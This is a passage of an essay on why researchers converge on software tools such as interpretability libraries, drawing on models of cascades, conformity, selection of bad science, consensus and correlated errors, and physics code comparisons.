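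Cascades are also fragile, unlike network effects, which get stronger with every user. One modest public result can break a cascade even after thousands of people have joined it. Suppose a cascade has formed on A, and somebody publishes a test that favours B and is as reliable as one researcher's own. The published test cancels one of the two tests that started the cascade. The next researcher whose own test favours B then has balanced evidence and chooses B.

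The 1992 paper includes a calculation of how much such results help. If private tests are right 75% of the time, a cascade in progress when the 1,000th person chooses is correct 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public test result per thousand people, and to 98% with ten. A few published comparisons could therefore make researchers much more likely to choose the better software, even in a field where hardly anyone makes their own comparisons.

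Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible real case of a cascade, in which 84 farmers in a New Mexico village were offered a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. None grew it in 1945 and 60% did in 1947, but by 1949 only 3% did, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse. This is weak evidence for a cascade, since the farmers could have tasted the corn themselves. It does show how quickly people can abandon a popular choice once they notice a fault that matters to them.

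If researchers prefer a library because they are copying each other's judgement of its accuracy, one credible public comparison that favours a rival should soon change what newcomers choose. Established users might switch more slowly because they also have old code to convert.

### When researchers want to agree

People may also follow a majority because being in the minority is unpleasant. A researcher who uses an unusual method may have to defend it to every reviewer, even if they are sure it is better. Brock and Durlauf (1999), in *A formal model of theory choice in science*, studied scientists who weigh the evidence for two theories but also want to agree with their colleagues. Their model works equally well for two libraries. In a simplified form, it is:

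m = tanh(h + Jm)

Here m is the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone uses the old library to +1 if everyone uses the new one. The variable h is the strength of the evidence for the new library, and J is how strongly other people's choices influence a scientist's own. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and +1. The original equation also multiplies h and J by a number that is larger when scientists' personal assessments differ less, and this version sets that number to 1.

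A solution is a balance of opinion that leads people to make the choices that produce that same balance. If J is below 1, there is only one solution for any given evidence, and the library better supported by the evidence has the majority. If J is above 1 and the evidence is not too one-sided, a majority for either library can sustain itself. The table shows what happens when J is 1.5 and nearly everyone starts with the old library.

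| Evidence for the new library (h) | Share using the old library (J = 1.5) | Share using the old library if nobody cared what others did (J = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.20 | 82% | 40% |
| 0.22 | 4% | 39% |

At h = 0.20, 60% of researchers would use the new library if they looked only at the evidence, but 82% still use the old one. Slightly more evidence would end the old majority. The tipping point is where the curve just touches the straight line, which requires J(1 − m²) = 1. With J = 1.5, this gives m = −0.577, and substituting that into the equation gives h ≈ 0.21.

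The collapse is also delayed. In Brock and Durlauf's model, scientists in each round respond to the balance of opinion in the previous one. If h rises from 0.20 to 0.22, the old library's share falls from 82% to 78% after ten rounds and 70% after twenty, then to 5% by the thirtieth. After ten rounds, an observer could easily conclude that the new evidence had not persuaded people.

Conformity therefore predicts that researchers will barely respond to evidence against their usual library for some time, then switch abruptly. A cascade would break much sooner. However, network effects could produce the same delay, because J could also represent the benefit of compatible code.

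Historians may also give too much credit to whatever evidence comes last. Brock and Durlauf give the example of Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations, which helped to win acceptance for relativity. Scientists already knew about the Michelson–Morley experiments and the oddities in Mercury's orbit, and without that evidence the eclipse observations might have changed far fewer minds. Similarly, a paper that seems to turn interpretability researchers against a method may owe much of its effect to earlier papers that seemed to have no effect.

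Conformity can also help a better option spread. At h = 0.22, 96% of researchers end up with the new library, compared with 61% if they ignored each other. A field can avoid the trap if its members differ enough in how they assess the evidence, or if its leaders decide on the evidence alone and others follow them. Brock and Durlauf warn that relying on leaders fails if they have a stake in the old theory. This is a concern for software because the most respected users of a library are often the people who wrote it.

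Nobody has measured J among interpretability researchers, and it could well be below 1. If it is, conformity would make the majority larger but could not sustain a majority that contradicts the evidence.

### Methods that spread because their users publish more

A method can become common without anyone copying the majority or judging the method to be better. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) attributes this to differences in how much laboratories publish. Laboratories that publish more get more funding and train more students, who take the laboratory's methods with them when they start their own groups.

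The model has 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, of which 10% are true. Each laboratory has a power W, its chance of detecting a true hypothesis, and a level of effort e between 1 and 100. Effort reduces the chance of confirming a false hypothesis, which is W / (1 + (1 − W)e). It also slows work, so the chance of starting a new study at each step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). Laboratories can publish only positive results. At the end of each step an old laboratory closes, and a new one inherits the methods of a successful laboratory with occasional small random changes.

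A laboratory with the starting values, a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, has a false-positive rate of 5%. It starts a study in about 62% of steps and gets a positive result from 12.5% of its studies. With the lowest possible effort, its false-positive rate would be 67%, and it would start a study at every step and get a positive result from 68% of them. It would publish nearly nine times as many papers, and 88% of them would be wrong, compared with 36% at the starting effort.

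When Smaldino and McElreath held power fixed and let effort evolve, effort fell over the generations and false discoveries became common. None of the simulated laboratories cheated or decided to be careless. Replication slowed the decline but didn't stop it, even when half of all studies were replications and the original laboratory lost 100 times as much from a failed replication as it had gained from the paper.

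In an unusually thorough check, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt this model from its written description, without first looking at the original code, and reported the results in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*. The main conclusion held, but they found that in one set of runs the original program had used the starting replication rate for every laboratory instead of each laboratory's own rate. With the error fixed, replication became very common for a while before low-effort new research displaced it. Numerous papers had cited the original findings before the error was found. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught it.

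As evidence that real fields behave like this, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated criticism. Selection would explain this, but so would researchers deliberately running small studies to publish more papers. Smaldino and McElreath accept that the data can't separate the two explanations.

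An interpretability library that cuts an experiment from a week to a day would let its users publish more and train more students on it, so its share would grow even if no one switched. This would do no harm if the time saved came from better engineering, but the library would also spread if researchers saved time by skipping checks, such as trying other pairs of prompts or comparing patching with ablation, and that would be harmful.

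According to *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, selection requires only that hiring and promotion have bottlenecks, and that getting through them is linked to measures such as the number of papers. Competition for research jobs in interpretability probably meets both conditions. But this kind of selection works through generations of students, and TransformerLens has been public for only four years, so selection is unlikely to have been the main cause of the library's early success.

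### What scientists give as their reasons

As a doctoral student in ecology, Lucas Joppa ran another scientist's program without recoding it or checking that it did what its paper described. Joppa knew the author, a reputable journal had published results from the program, and many others had used it. After a supervisor objected, Joppa began to wonder how common the practice was. Later, while a researcher at Microsoft, Joppa helped survey scientists who model where species live. *Troubling Trends in the Use of Scientific Software*, published in *Science* in 2013, reported some of the results.

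Only 8% of respondents said a primary reason for choosing their software was that they had validated it against other methods themselves. Nearly 30% cited validation by others in peer-reviewed publications, as did 57% of users of packages that need no programming. Joppa notes that the reviewers of those publications had rarely examined the software's code. A close colleague's recommendation was a reason for 18%, another personal recommendation for 9%, and the developer's reputation for 7%.

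The 8% figure suggests that few of these scientists would have given their own tests as the main reason they used their software. The other 92% may still have done some testing, since someone might choose a program because it was free and then check it carefully.

*Scientists and software* (Ahmed, McInerny and colleagues, 2015) reports the full survey, which 364 people completed in June and July 2011. The most common reason for choosing a program was that it was free, followed by versatility, ease of use and being the most recognised tool in the discipline. The next reason was "It is the only tool I know how to use", which ranked ahead of validation by others.

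Of 361 respondents, 241 thought the methods needed improvement, and only 48 thought they adequately accounted for uncertainty. Yet few had stopped using a program they had adopted. This is close to direct evidence that a tool can be widely used despite widespread doubts about its methods.

The researchers recruited respondents through more than 130 contacts, scientific blogs and software forums, so the sample wasn't random, and people don't always know or report their real reasons. Ecologists in 2011 may also differ from interpretability researchers, who write more code and study software for a living. Even so, *Software search is not a science, even among scientists* (Hucka and Graham, 2018) found a similar pattern in several scientific and engineering fields, where people mostly looked for software through general web searches, colleagues' opinions and the literature.

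### What people do when they can see a ranking

Unlike surveys, download records show what people did. Duan, Gu and Whinston (2008), in *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet*, studied downloads of free programs on CNET, a website that ranked them by popularity. Downloads jumped or dropped when a program's rank changed. A program doesn't get better by moving from fifth place to fourth, so users were apparently responding to the rank itself. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for network effects, word of mouth and the usual growth of a new product. They also found that user reviews made no difference to downloads of the most popular program, as you would expect if people were ignoring other evidence.

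This fits a cascade, but a higher rank may also just make a program easier to find. In *Herding and Software Adoption*, Zhao, Tian and Xue also found that, among apps with similar numbers of downloads, people were more likely to stop using the higher-ranked ones. This suggests that rankings had led some people to apps that didn't suit them. It also shows that people could correct the mistake after trying the app, at least when they could notice the problem.

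Interpretability researchers see which library other papers used, how many stars it has on GitHub and what their colleagues import. They don't see a download ranking when they install a library from PyPI, but the signals they do see could start a cascade in the same way. Nobody seems to have tested how strongly researchers respond to these signals.

### Trust in explanation tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use tools meant to explain machine-learning models. They observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. Participants used either SHAP, a popular package that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, or a type of model designed to be easy to read. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

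Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Different methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Practitioners had no accepted standard for deciding which explanation was right, and they tended to resolve the conflicts with improvised rules of thumb.

Both studies suggest that people can use an explanation tool regularly without being able to judge it. But the samples were small or self-selected, and the participants were building ordinary prediction models. A researcher who spends years on activation patching may understand its limits much better.

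Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a mechanistic interpretability workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students learned the logit lens, which translates a model's activations at each layer into the closest words in its vocabulary. They worked through a notebook that ran Llama 3.1 8B remotely, then explored their own questions. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. In one case, "steward" appeared in a model's earlier layers as the counterpart of "pilot", but the final answer was different.

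The students had much more trouble deciding what their results meant. One was unsure how to draw general conclusions about the model from them. When the researchers asked for the students' views of interpretability techniques, several either declined to take a view or said they trusted the logit lens because of their interaction with the facilitators. Lincroft and colleagues don't say how many gave each answer. The group was also tiny and came from a single discipline, so we can't infer from the workshop how often beginners trust a technique because of who taught it. But it does show that some people can use a technique competently while knowing that they have no independent grounds for trusting it.

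### When a recommendation carries evidence

Trusting experts is reasonable, and no scientist could check every tool they use. A student who accepts an instructor's word about the logit lens may well be more likely to be right than one who relies on an afternoon of experiments. But what an outsider can learn about the tool from that student's choice depends on what the instructor did to evaluate it.

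A recommendation passes on a judgement if opposite test results would have changed it. In the earlier example, if one colleague tests both libraries and recommends A, the odds that A is better are about 2.3 to 1. If a second colleague tests them separately and also recommends A, the odds rise to 5.4 to 1. But if the second colleague only repeats the first one's advice, the odds stay at 2.3 to 1, however sincere the advice is. The listener can often tell the difference by asking each colleague what they checked.

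A listener can also easily mistake an expert's judgement that a tool is convenient for a judgement that it is accurate. An expert who has used TransformerLens for years has excellent evidence about whether it is pleasant to use and whether its maintainers answer questions. Those years of use are not evidence about whether activation patching identifies the components that matter, unless the expert has tested that too.

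Reading the original research has a similar limit. In the survey by Ahmed and colleagues, 281 of 358 respondents said they consulted the original papers on their methods, a more diligent picture than the 8% figure might suggest. A good methods paper gives readers evidence about the method, but the software may not implement it correctly. Ahmed and colleagues point out that developers also change programs after publication and rarely report the details.

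The ecologist Carl Boettiger replied to Joppa's team in *comforting trends in scientific software use* (2013), defending following other users. He would trust software with a long development history and an engaged user base much more than software that had only passed peer review. Users find and report bugs better than reviewers can in a few hours.

This argument works well for faults that users can see. Each bug report is separate evidence, and a library still in use after thousands of them has been well tested. But the bug in AFNI's cluster test remained for 15 years, and the correction to the code for Smaldino and McElreath's paper was published more than six years after the paper. In both cases the results looked plausible. So the number of users is better evidence that a library runs reliably than that its methods are accurate.

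The students at the PatchLens workshop may have been right to trust their facilitators. If the facilitators had tested the logit lens on models whose workings they already knew, the students' trust rested on good evidence, even though the students hadn't seen it. But the students' use of the logit lens would add no further evidence that it works.

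## What agreement on a method's merits requires

A student who trusts the logit lens because a facilitator recommended it may write the same code as a researcher who has tested it on a dozen models, but only the researcher's choice reflects a judgement about the method. A field has converged by judgement when its members have evidence about whether a method is correct and would have chosen differently if that evidence had shown the opposite.

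Researchers agree on a method's merits only if evidence of its correctness led them to choose it and bad results would have put them off. The first condition fails when researchers cite a validation study in support of a tool they had already settled on. The second fails when a research group adopts a library after a favourable test but would have blamed an unfavourable one on how somebody ran the test. Someone who times two libraries and picks the faster one has made a good judgement, but about speed rather than correctness.

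A field can converge on a library by judgement even if only a few users test it. Ten testers among 500 users are enough if the rest would have followed their advice to keep the library or drop it, and if the ten would have dropped it after bad results. The second condition fails if, for example, the ten would have kept the library anyway to run their supervisors' old code.

### Why a tool spread and whether it is right

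Even if a method is correct, a field may have adopted it for unrelated reasons, and looking at the evidence doesn't guarantee that a field will adopt a correct method.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted on evidence | Antibiotics for stomach ulcers | Acid reducers as the remedy for stomach ulcers |
| Adopted for convenience | LAPACK's matrix routines | The lenient cluster threshold in brain imaging |

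*When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller, 2013) recounts the episode behind both ulcer examples. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. An influential 1954 paper by Palmer, a prominent scientist, seemed to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for showing that the bacterial theory was right. The acid theory only partly belongs in the "evidence" row, because Palmer's standing and the drug companies' interest in selling antacids also helped protect it.

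LAPACK, a library of matrix routines first released in 1992, is both locked in and accurate. So many programs call its routines by name that developers of faster versions keep the names. Most researchers who solve a set of equations in NumPy run one of these versions without having chosen it. For well-behaved problems, the answers are accurate to nearly the last digit the computer stores.

TransformerLens's methods could be correct even if the library spread mainly through courses and old notebooks. As the philosopher Boaz Miller points out, a claim can be true even when the agreement on it is poorly grounded. Such agreement just gives outsiders no extra reason to believe the claim. For example, someone might think a library's methods are 50% likely to be correct before learning that it is popular. If it would have become equally popular whether or not its methods were correct, their estimate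 should stay at 50%. If correct methods were twice as likely to become standard as incorrect ones, it should rise to 67%.

### What "correct" can mean for a library

People who call a library correct may mean that its code reproduces the original model's numbers, that its operations do what their names describe, or that the conclusions researchers draw from those operations are valid.

Developers can easily check a library's outputs against the original model, as the TransformerLens team does when it compares a wrapped model's logits with Hugging Face's. Checking that an operation does what its name describes takes more work. A patching function, for example, should replace the chosen activation and change nothing else before the model computes its next step. An operation can fail even when the library's outputs match the model's exactly, as the handwritten attribution did in the earlier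 example with "Paris" and "Rome".

Reaching a valid conclusion is harder still. Suppose two attention heads can each supply the right answer, contributing 3 apiece, and the model's preference for that answer equals the larger of the two contributions. If a researcher ablates either head alone by setting its output to zero, the preference stays at 3. It falls to 0 only when both are ablated. A researcher who ablates one head at a time could easily conclude that neither matters.

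In this example, the library reproduced the model exactly and the ablation worked as intended. The mistake was to infer from the unchanged output that the head does nothing. Comparing logits with Hugging Face's doesn't test that inference, however often they match, and a more precise library would also return 3. It is still worth checking that the library matches the model, since wrong numbers can lead to a wrong conclusion even when the reasoning is sound, but this is only one of several things that have to be right.

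### Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus

Miller asks when an outsider who can't check a claim directly may believe it because the experts agree. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is reasonable to believe the best available explanation of a fact.
2. Experts may agree because they know something, but they may also agree through luck, through shared misfortune, or for reasons unrelated to the truth.
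3. These alternatives explain an agreement poorly if the experts mean the same thing by it, base it on varied evidence that seems to point one way, and come from diverse backgrounds.
4. An agreement that meets all three conditions is therefore likely to rest on knowledge.

People can agree on the right answer by luck, as if they had read the correct time from a stopped clock. They can also agree on a wrong answer through misfortune, when a shared bias or misleading evidence keeps leading them to it and they have little chance of finding out. The users of AFNI's faulty cluster test were in much the same position for 15 years. Agreement can also be unrelated to the truth. Miller's example is a 1956 report on atomic radiation, in which leading American geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought that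 the public coped badly with uncertainty.

Miller doesn't require everyone to agree. If each of 100 researchers is 95% likely to accept a claim, there is a 0.6% chance that all of them accept it, but about a 99% chance that at least 90 do. Miller (2024) returns to consensus in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* and also considers how to deal with dissent.

People can form a consensus on a claim without believing it, as long as they agree to take it for granted in their shared work. Some eighteenth-century scientists calculated with caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, without believing that it existed. Similarly, a researcher can patch activations every day and privately doubt the results, so we can't infer what researchers believe from the software they use.

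The parties must mean the same thing by what they agree on, a condition Miller calls social calibration. They need to share standards of evidence, a formalism such as a set of equations, and a picture of what the world contains. Otherwise their agreement may be only verbal. For example, delegates at a 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo agreed on terms such as "reproductive rights" partly by leaving their meaning open.

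Two researchers can agree that "activation patching works" but mean different things by it. One may mean that it finds activations that are enough to produce an answer, and the other that it finds where the model stores a fact. Sharing a library gives them the same hook names and arithmetic, but they still have to decide how large an effect must be before they count an attention head as part of the explanation.

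The philosopher Steve Fuller objected that a shared formalism isn't enough for consensus, because it can hide conceptual differences that surface later. Miller replies with the example of quantum mechanics, where physicists use the same mathematics but disagree about what it implies about reality. They do have a consensus, but it covers only what the rival interpretations share. By that standard, users of the same interpretability library might agree on little beyond the output of a patching experiment.

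Miller calls varied evidence "apparent consilience". The idea began with the intuition that agreement counts for more when people reach it independently. Alvin Goldman pointed out that the agreement of a guru's followers adds no support to the guru's opinion, however many followers there are. But scientists who criticise each other's work and divide up the labour depend heavily on one another, and their conclusions are often better for it. Aviezer Tucker therefore looked at groups, and argued that agreement in a large, uncoerced group probably reflects knowledge if the members share no bias or interest that could explain it.

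Miller thinks the ulcer case shows why this fails. Different groups had different reasons to prefer the same mistaken acid theory, including Palmer's reputation, the belief that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and profits from antacids. So it is safer to ask for varied evidence directly. For activation patching, this might mean requiring that ablation, analysis of the model's weights, and tests on models with a known mechanism all identify the same components. Three patching studies of GPT-2 small would count for much less, even if unconnected teams ran them.

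Scientists have no single accepted method for combining different kinds of evidence, so Miller asks only that the evidence seem to agree, with nothing contrary ignored or suppressed. This makes the condition usable but also easy to satisfy by accident. If researchers tend not to publish patching experiments that give confusing results, the published results will seem to an outsider to agree.

Miller argues that a consensus needs diverse researchers as well as diverse evidence, partly because diversity protects against biases that nobody has thought of. In Miller's hypothetical example, there is a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, based on several kinds of study that all agree, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for every study. The funding is then another good explanation for the agreement.

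Agreement that a library is good is weaker evidence if the people vouching for it learned from the same course, depend on the same funder, or wrote it. Agreement from developers of rival packages would be stronger evidence, since they would gain from finding a fault. Interpretability is still a small field with a few well-known training programmes, so agreement among its researchers may not be independent even if its methods are sound.

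You could object that diversity isn't a separate requirement. The tobacco money matters because it could have affected all the studies at once, which makes them less varied than they looked. On this view, the test is still whether the lines of evidence could all be wrong for the same reason, and the researchers' backgrounds are a clue to that. Miller would reply that we need the clue because we rarely know everything that shaped a study. This seems right in practice, whether or not diversity counts as a separate requirement.

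A more serious difficulty is that the conditions can be met to different degrees and Miller gives no scale, so two people could apply them to the same library and disagree. Miller also assumes that the outsider has no other way to find out. This is usually false for a library's numbers and operations, which anyone with some time can test. The conditions are most useful for the inferences, which are hardest to check independently.

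### How many opinions 500 users are worth

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century why large groups can be so reliable. Suppose n people, an odd number, vote on which of two methods is better. Each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as n grows. With p at 60%, the majority in a group of 11 is right 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right 98% of the time. In a group of 501, the majority is wrong about three times in a million.

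The theorem also implies that when p is below 50%, adding voters makes the majority less likely to pick the better method. If p is 45%, perhaps because the worse method produces more attractive results, the majority of 101 voters picks the better one only 16% of the time. Miller warns that it is hard to tell in a real case whether people judge independently, or whether each is more likely to be right than wrong.

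Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for users of a library, and a small failure has a large effect. Suppose that n people each estimate how accurate a method is. Their errors all have variance σ², which measures their typical size, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average estimate is:

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With m independent people, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

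m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 500 users and a correlation of 0.1, this is 500/50.9, or about 10.

| Users | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 83.5 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 98.1 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The group is never worth more than 1/ρ independent opinions, however large it gets. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that, in general, dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile because each additional one contributes so little.

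The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, but votes behave similarly. Suppose each of 500 users is right 60% of the time, and shared influences, which raise or lower everyone's chances together, give their votes a correlation of 0.1. In a standard model of such votes, the majority is right about 73% of the time, the same as for ten equally accurate independent voters who break ties with a coin toss.

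Here ρ is the correlation between people's mistakes. The value of m falls when the same tutorial, test prompt or default would mislead all the users, but not when they agree because they have all seen the truth. Nobody has measured ρ for interpretability researchers, so 0.1 is only an illustration. It may well be too low for people who took the same course and analysed the same model.

If the correlation between users' errors were 0.1, 500 users would count as 9.8 independent opinions, and increasing their number to 5,000 would add less than 0.2. Adding one equally accurate researcher whose errors were unrelated to everyone else's would add a full independent opinion. A single test by an outsider can therefore be more informative than thousands of new downloads.

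### Agreeing too soon

Researchers who share results quickly can also abandon a good method before learning enough about it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with a model in which researchers choose between an old method, known to succeed 50% of the time, and a new one that succeeds either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. In each round, they choose the method they think is better, try it 1,000 times, and update their beliefs based on their own results and those of their contacts.

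The new method is better, but it can still produce poor results by chance. If everyone sees those results, they may all go back to the old method, and nobody will collect the data that would reveal the mistake. If the researchers form a ring and each talks only to two neighbours, the poor results spread slowly, and somebody is more likely to keep testing the new method until its advantage shows. Zollman found that sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were right more often.

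Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. For most settings, the benefit of the ring disappeared. With ten researchers and a new method that succeeded 51% of the time, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points, and at 52.5% or more there was none. In groups of 100 with Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average to agree, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

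Limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard because there were few researchers, the batches of data were small and the methods were almost equally good. Comparing the accuracy of interpretability methods could be such a problem, but Rosenstock and colleagues caution that we don't know which settings match any real community. They also think there are better remedies than keeping researchers ignorant of each other's data. Some researchers could keep testing the less promising method, or the field could require more data before settling a question.

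The need for some temporary disagreement held up in all the models that *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* discusses. The paper describes this "transient diversity" as exploring rival theories in parallel for long enough to identify the best one, and then converging on it. So early unanimity about a library is a slightly bad sign, unless one method is obviously better. The danger of converging too early is smaller for software than in Zollman's model, where people only get data on the method they use. One research group can run several libraries on the same task and publish all the results, whatever its members use for their own work.

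### How physicists checked their codes

Materials physicists have made this kind of comparison on a large scale. Density-functional theory lets them predict a crystal's properties from quantum mechanics by calculating its electron density, which is far easier than tracking every electron's interactions. The theory is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, so physicists use approximations. After choosing an approximation, they still need a program to solve the resulting equations.

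Different programs using the same functional should give the same answer, but for a long time their answers differed slightly. Published predictions of the spacing between silicon's atoms differed from one another about as much as they differed from experiment. *Reproducibility in density-functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, 2016) compared 15 programs. In 18,602 calculations, 69 developers and expert users tested 40 versions of the method on crystals of 71 elements.

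For each crystal, they computed how the energy changes as the crystal is squeezed or stretched, lined up two programs' curves at their lowest points, and measured the gap between them:

Δ = √(average of [E₁(V) − E₂(V)]²)

E₁ and E₂ are the energies from the two programs at volume V, and the average covers volumes within 6% of the crystal's natural volume. The researchers then averaged Δ over the 71 elements.

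Codes that treat every electron explicitly, which physicists regard as the gold standard, differed by at most 1 meV (a thousandth of an electronvolt) per atom. For copper, silver and gold, the average difference between these codes was 0.8 meV, while sets of high-quality experimental measurements differed by 1.0 meV. Most recent versions of the faster codes, which replace the inner electrons with an approximation called a pseudopotential, agreed about as well, but some older pseudopotentials did clearly worse. The researchers could explain some of the remaining differences. When four similar codes used matching settings for osmium, three agreed to within 0.04 meV, and the fourth differed by about 0.2 meV, partly because it handles relativity differently.

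Bosoni, Beal and colleagues (2023), in *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations*, made the test harder. They used two all-electron codes to compute the curves for 960 crystals, four of the pure element and six oxides for each of 96 elements. They also replaced Δ, which exaggerates differences for stiff materials, with two measures that don't. The codes were in excellent agreement on 883 crystals, meaning roughly that one code's curve accounted for at least 99.6% of the variation in the other's. Only four crystals fell short of "good" agreement.

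Bosoni and colleagues then compared nine pseudopotential methods with these results. In response, the maintainers of one widely available collection replaced its pseudopotentials for 14 elements with others that matched the reference better. This meets the definition of convergence by judgement, because evidence about correctness changed what people used, and different evidence would have led to different replacements.

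But the tests compared programs that all used the same functional, PBE. If PBE gives the wrong spacing for some material, every program that solves the equations properly will give the same wrong spacing. Lejaeghere and colleagues call agreement between codes "precision" and agreement with experiment "accuracy", and their study tested only precision. The two reference codes in the later study also represent electrons in much the same way, so a fault in that shared approach might not have shown up.

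The agreement doesn't automatically extend to other uses of the same programs either. Bosoni and colleagues kept their settings consistent for each crystal but not between crystals, so they warn against using their energies to compare different oxides of an element. The errors in such comparisons can reach 1 eV per atom, a thousand times the largest difference between all-electron codes in the 2016 study.

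Researchers could test interpretability libraries in a similar way by running the same patching experiment on the same model in TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene. Close agreement would be good evidence that all three reproduce the model and perform the same operation. It wouldn't show that patching identifies the components responsible for an answer, just as agreement between physics codes doesn't show that PBE is accurate. Physicists can check PBE's accuracy by measuring a silicon crystal. Interpretability researchers mostly can't make a comparable check, except on models whose mechanism they built themselves.

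The physics comparison also came when researchers were already publishing more than 15,000 papers a year with these codes, so it can't explain why they had adopted them. Physicists could make the comparison only because they had kept many codes in use. If every interpretability researcher used the same library, they would have no results from another library to compare with their own.

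## Observations that would tell the causes apart

Maintainers replaced the pseudopotentials that had done badly in the physicists' comparison, so the evidence behind their choice is clear. A library's market share does not show why researchers chose it. If 70% of interpretability researchers use one library, they may have tested it, learned it on a course or copied a colleague.

Economists and statisticians have shown that observers often can't separate the causes even with more detailed data on who uses what, such as the library's share in every research group or the month in which each person adopted it.

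### Why members of a group act alike

People in the same research group tend to use the same software. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1993) asked what an observer can learn from such a pattern about whether the members influence one another. In *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, Manski (2000) set out three possible explanations for it.

With an endogenous interaction, a researcher is more likely to use TransformerLens because colleagues use it. With a contextual interaction, the choice depends on what the colleagues are like, regardless of which software they use. For example, plain PyTorch hooks might be practical for everyone in a group with several strong engineers, because there is always somebody to ask. With correlated effects, group members act alike because they are similar people or work in similar surroundings, not because they affect each other.

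Correlated effects include both explanations that matter most here. Members of a group may all use a library because they took the same course, or because they read the same study showing that its methods work. Proving that researchers never influenced one another would therefore not show that they judged the library to be correct.

It is hard to get even that far. Suppose TransformerLens suits work on small models, and a group does a share s of its work on them. Each member's use of the library depends partly on the work and partly on the colleagues:

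y = b·ȳ + (1 − b)·s

Here y is the share of a member's projects that use the library, ȳ is the group's average, and b is the strength of the colleagues' influence, from 0 to just below 1. If the members are all alike, y equals ȳ and the equation reduces to ȳ = s, which does not depend on b. A group that does 80% of its work on small models will use the library for 80% of its projects, whether its members ignore each other or pay each other a lot of attention.

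Manski calls this the reflection problem because it resembles watching a person and their mirror image move together without knowing which causes the other's movements. The average changes with the individuals because it is calculated from them.

An intervention would tell the causes apart. Suppose a funder pays five of the group's ten members to use another library for everything. If b is 0, the other five keep using TransformerLens for 80% of their projects. If b is 0.5, their use falls to 53%, because they respond to the drop in the group's average. Manski gives the example of tutoring some of the pupils in a school, which also helps the others if pupils influence each other.

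The problem gets worse when the observer doesn't know who influences whom. Suppose someone sorts researchers by the first letter of their surname, calculates the average use of TransformerLens for each letter, and fits a straight line predicting each person's use from the average for their letter. The slope will be exactly 1, which looks like perfect conformity within each letter group. Any other grouping would give the same slope, as long as the groups' averages differ. As Manski points out, data on behaviour alone therefore can't disprove the claim that people conform to a group if the person making the claim is free to choose the group. In interpretability, the relevant group might be a laboratory, a course cohort or a Discord channel.

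The analysis can still work with added assumptions. If people respond to what their colleagues did last month, for example, the delay separates the cause from the effect. But the observer has to know in advance that the delay is a month, and the conclusion is unreliable if that is wrong.

### Collaborators who were already similar

If one researcher starts using a library in March and a collaborator follows in May, the dates alone don't show that the first influenced the second. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) explains why.

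"Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies" begins with a parent's question: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because his friend Joey's example inspired him. The two may instead have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they share a taste for thrills that also drew them to roller-coasters. Or they may both be on a bridge that is collapsing, and jumping is safer than staying. Convergence by shared judgement resembles this last case, because researchers choose the same software for the same good reason and don't need to copy one another.

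Homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, is hardest to rule out when nobody has recorded the similarity. Suppose Ana and Ben became collaborators because they are both interested in small circuits, an interest that also makes TransformerLens attractive. Ana's use of the library in March suggests that she has this interest and, because they collaborate, that Ben does too, which helps predict what he will use in May. Ana's choice therefore predicts Ben's later choice even if he has never seen her code.

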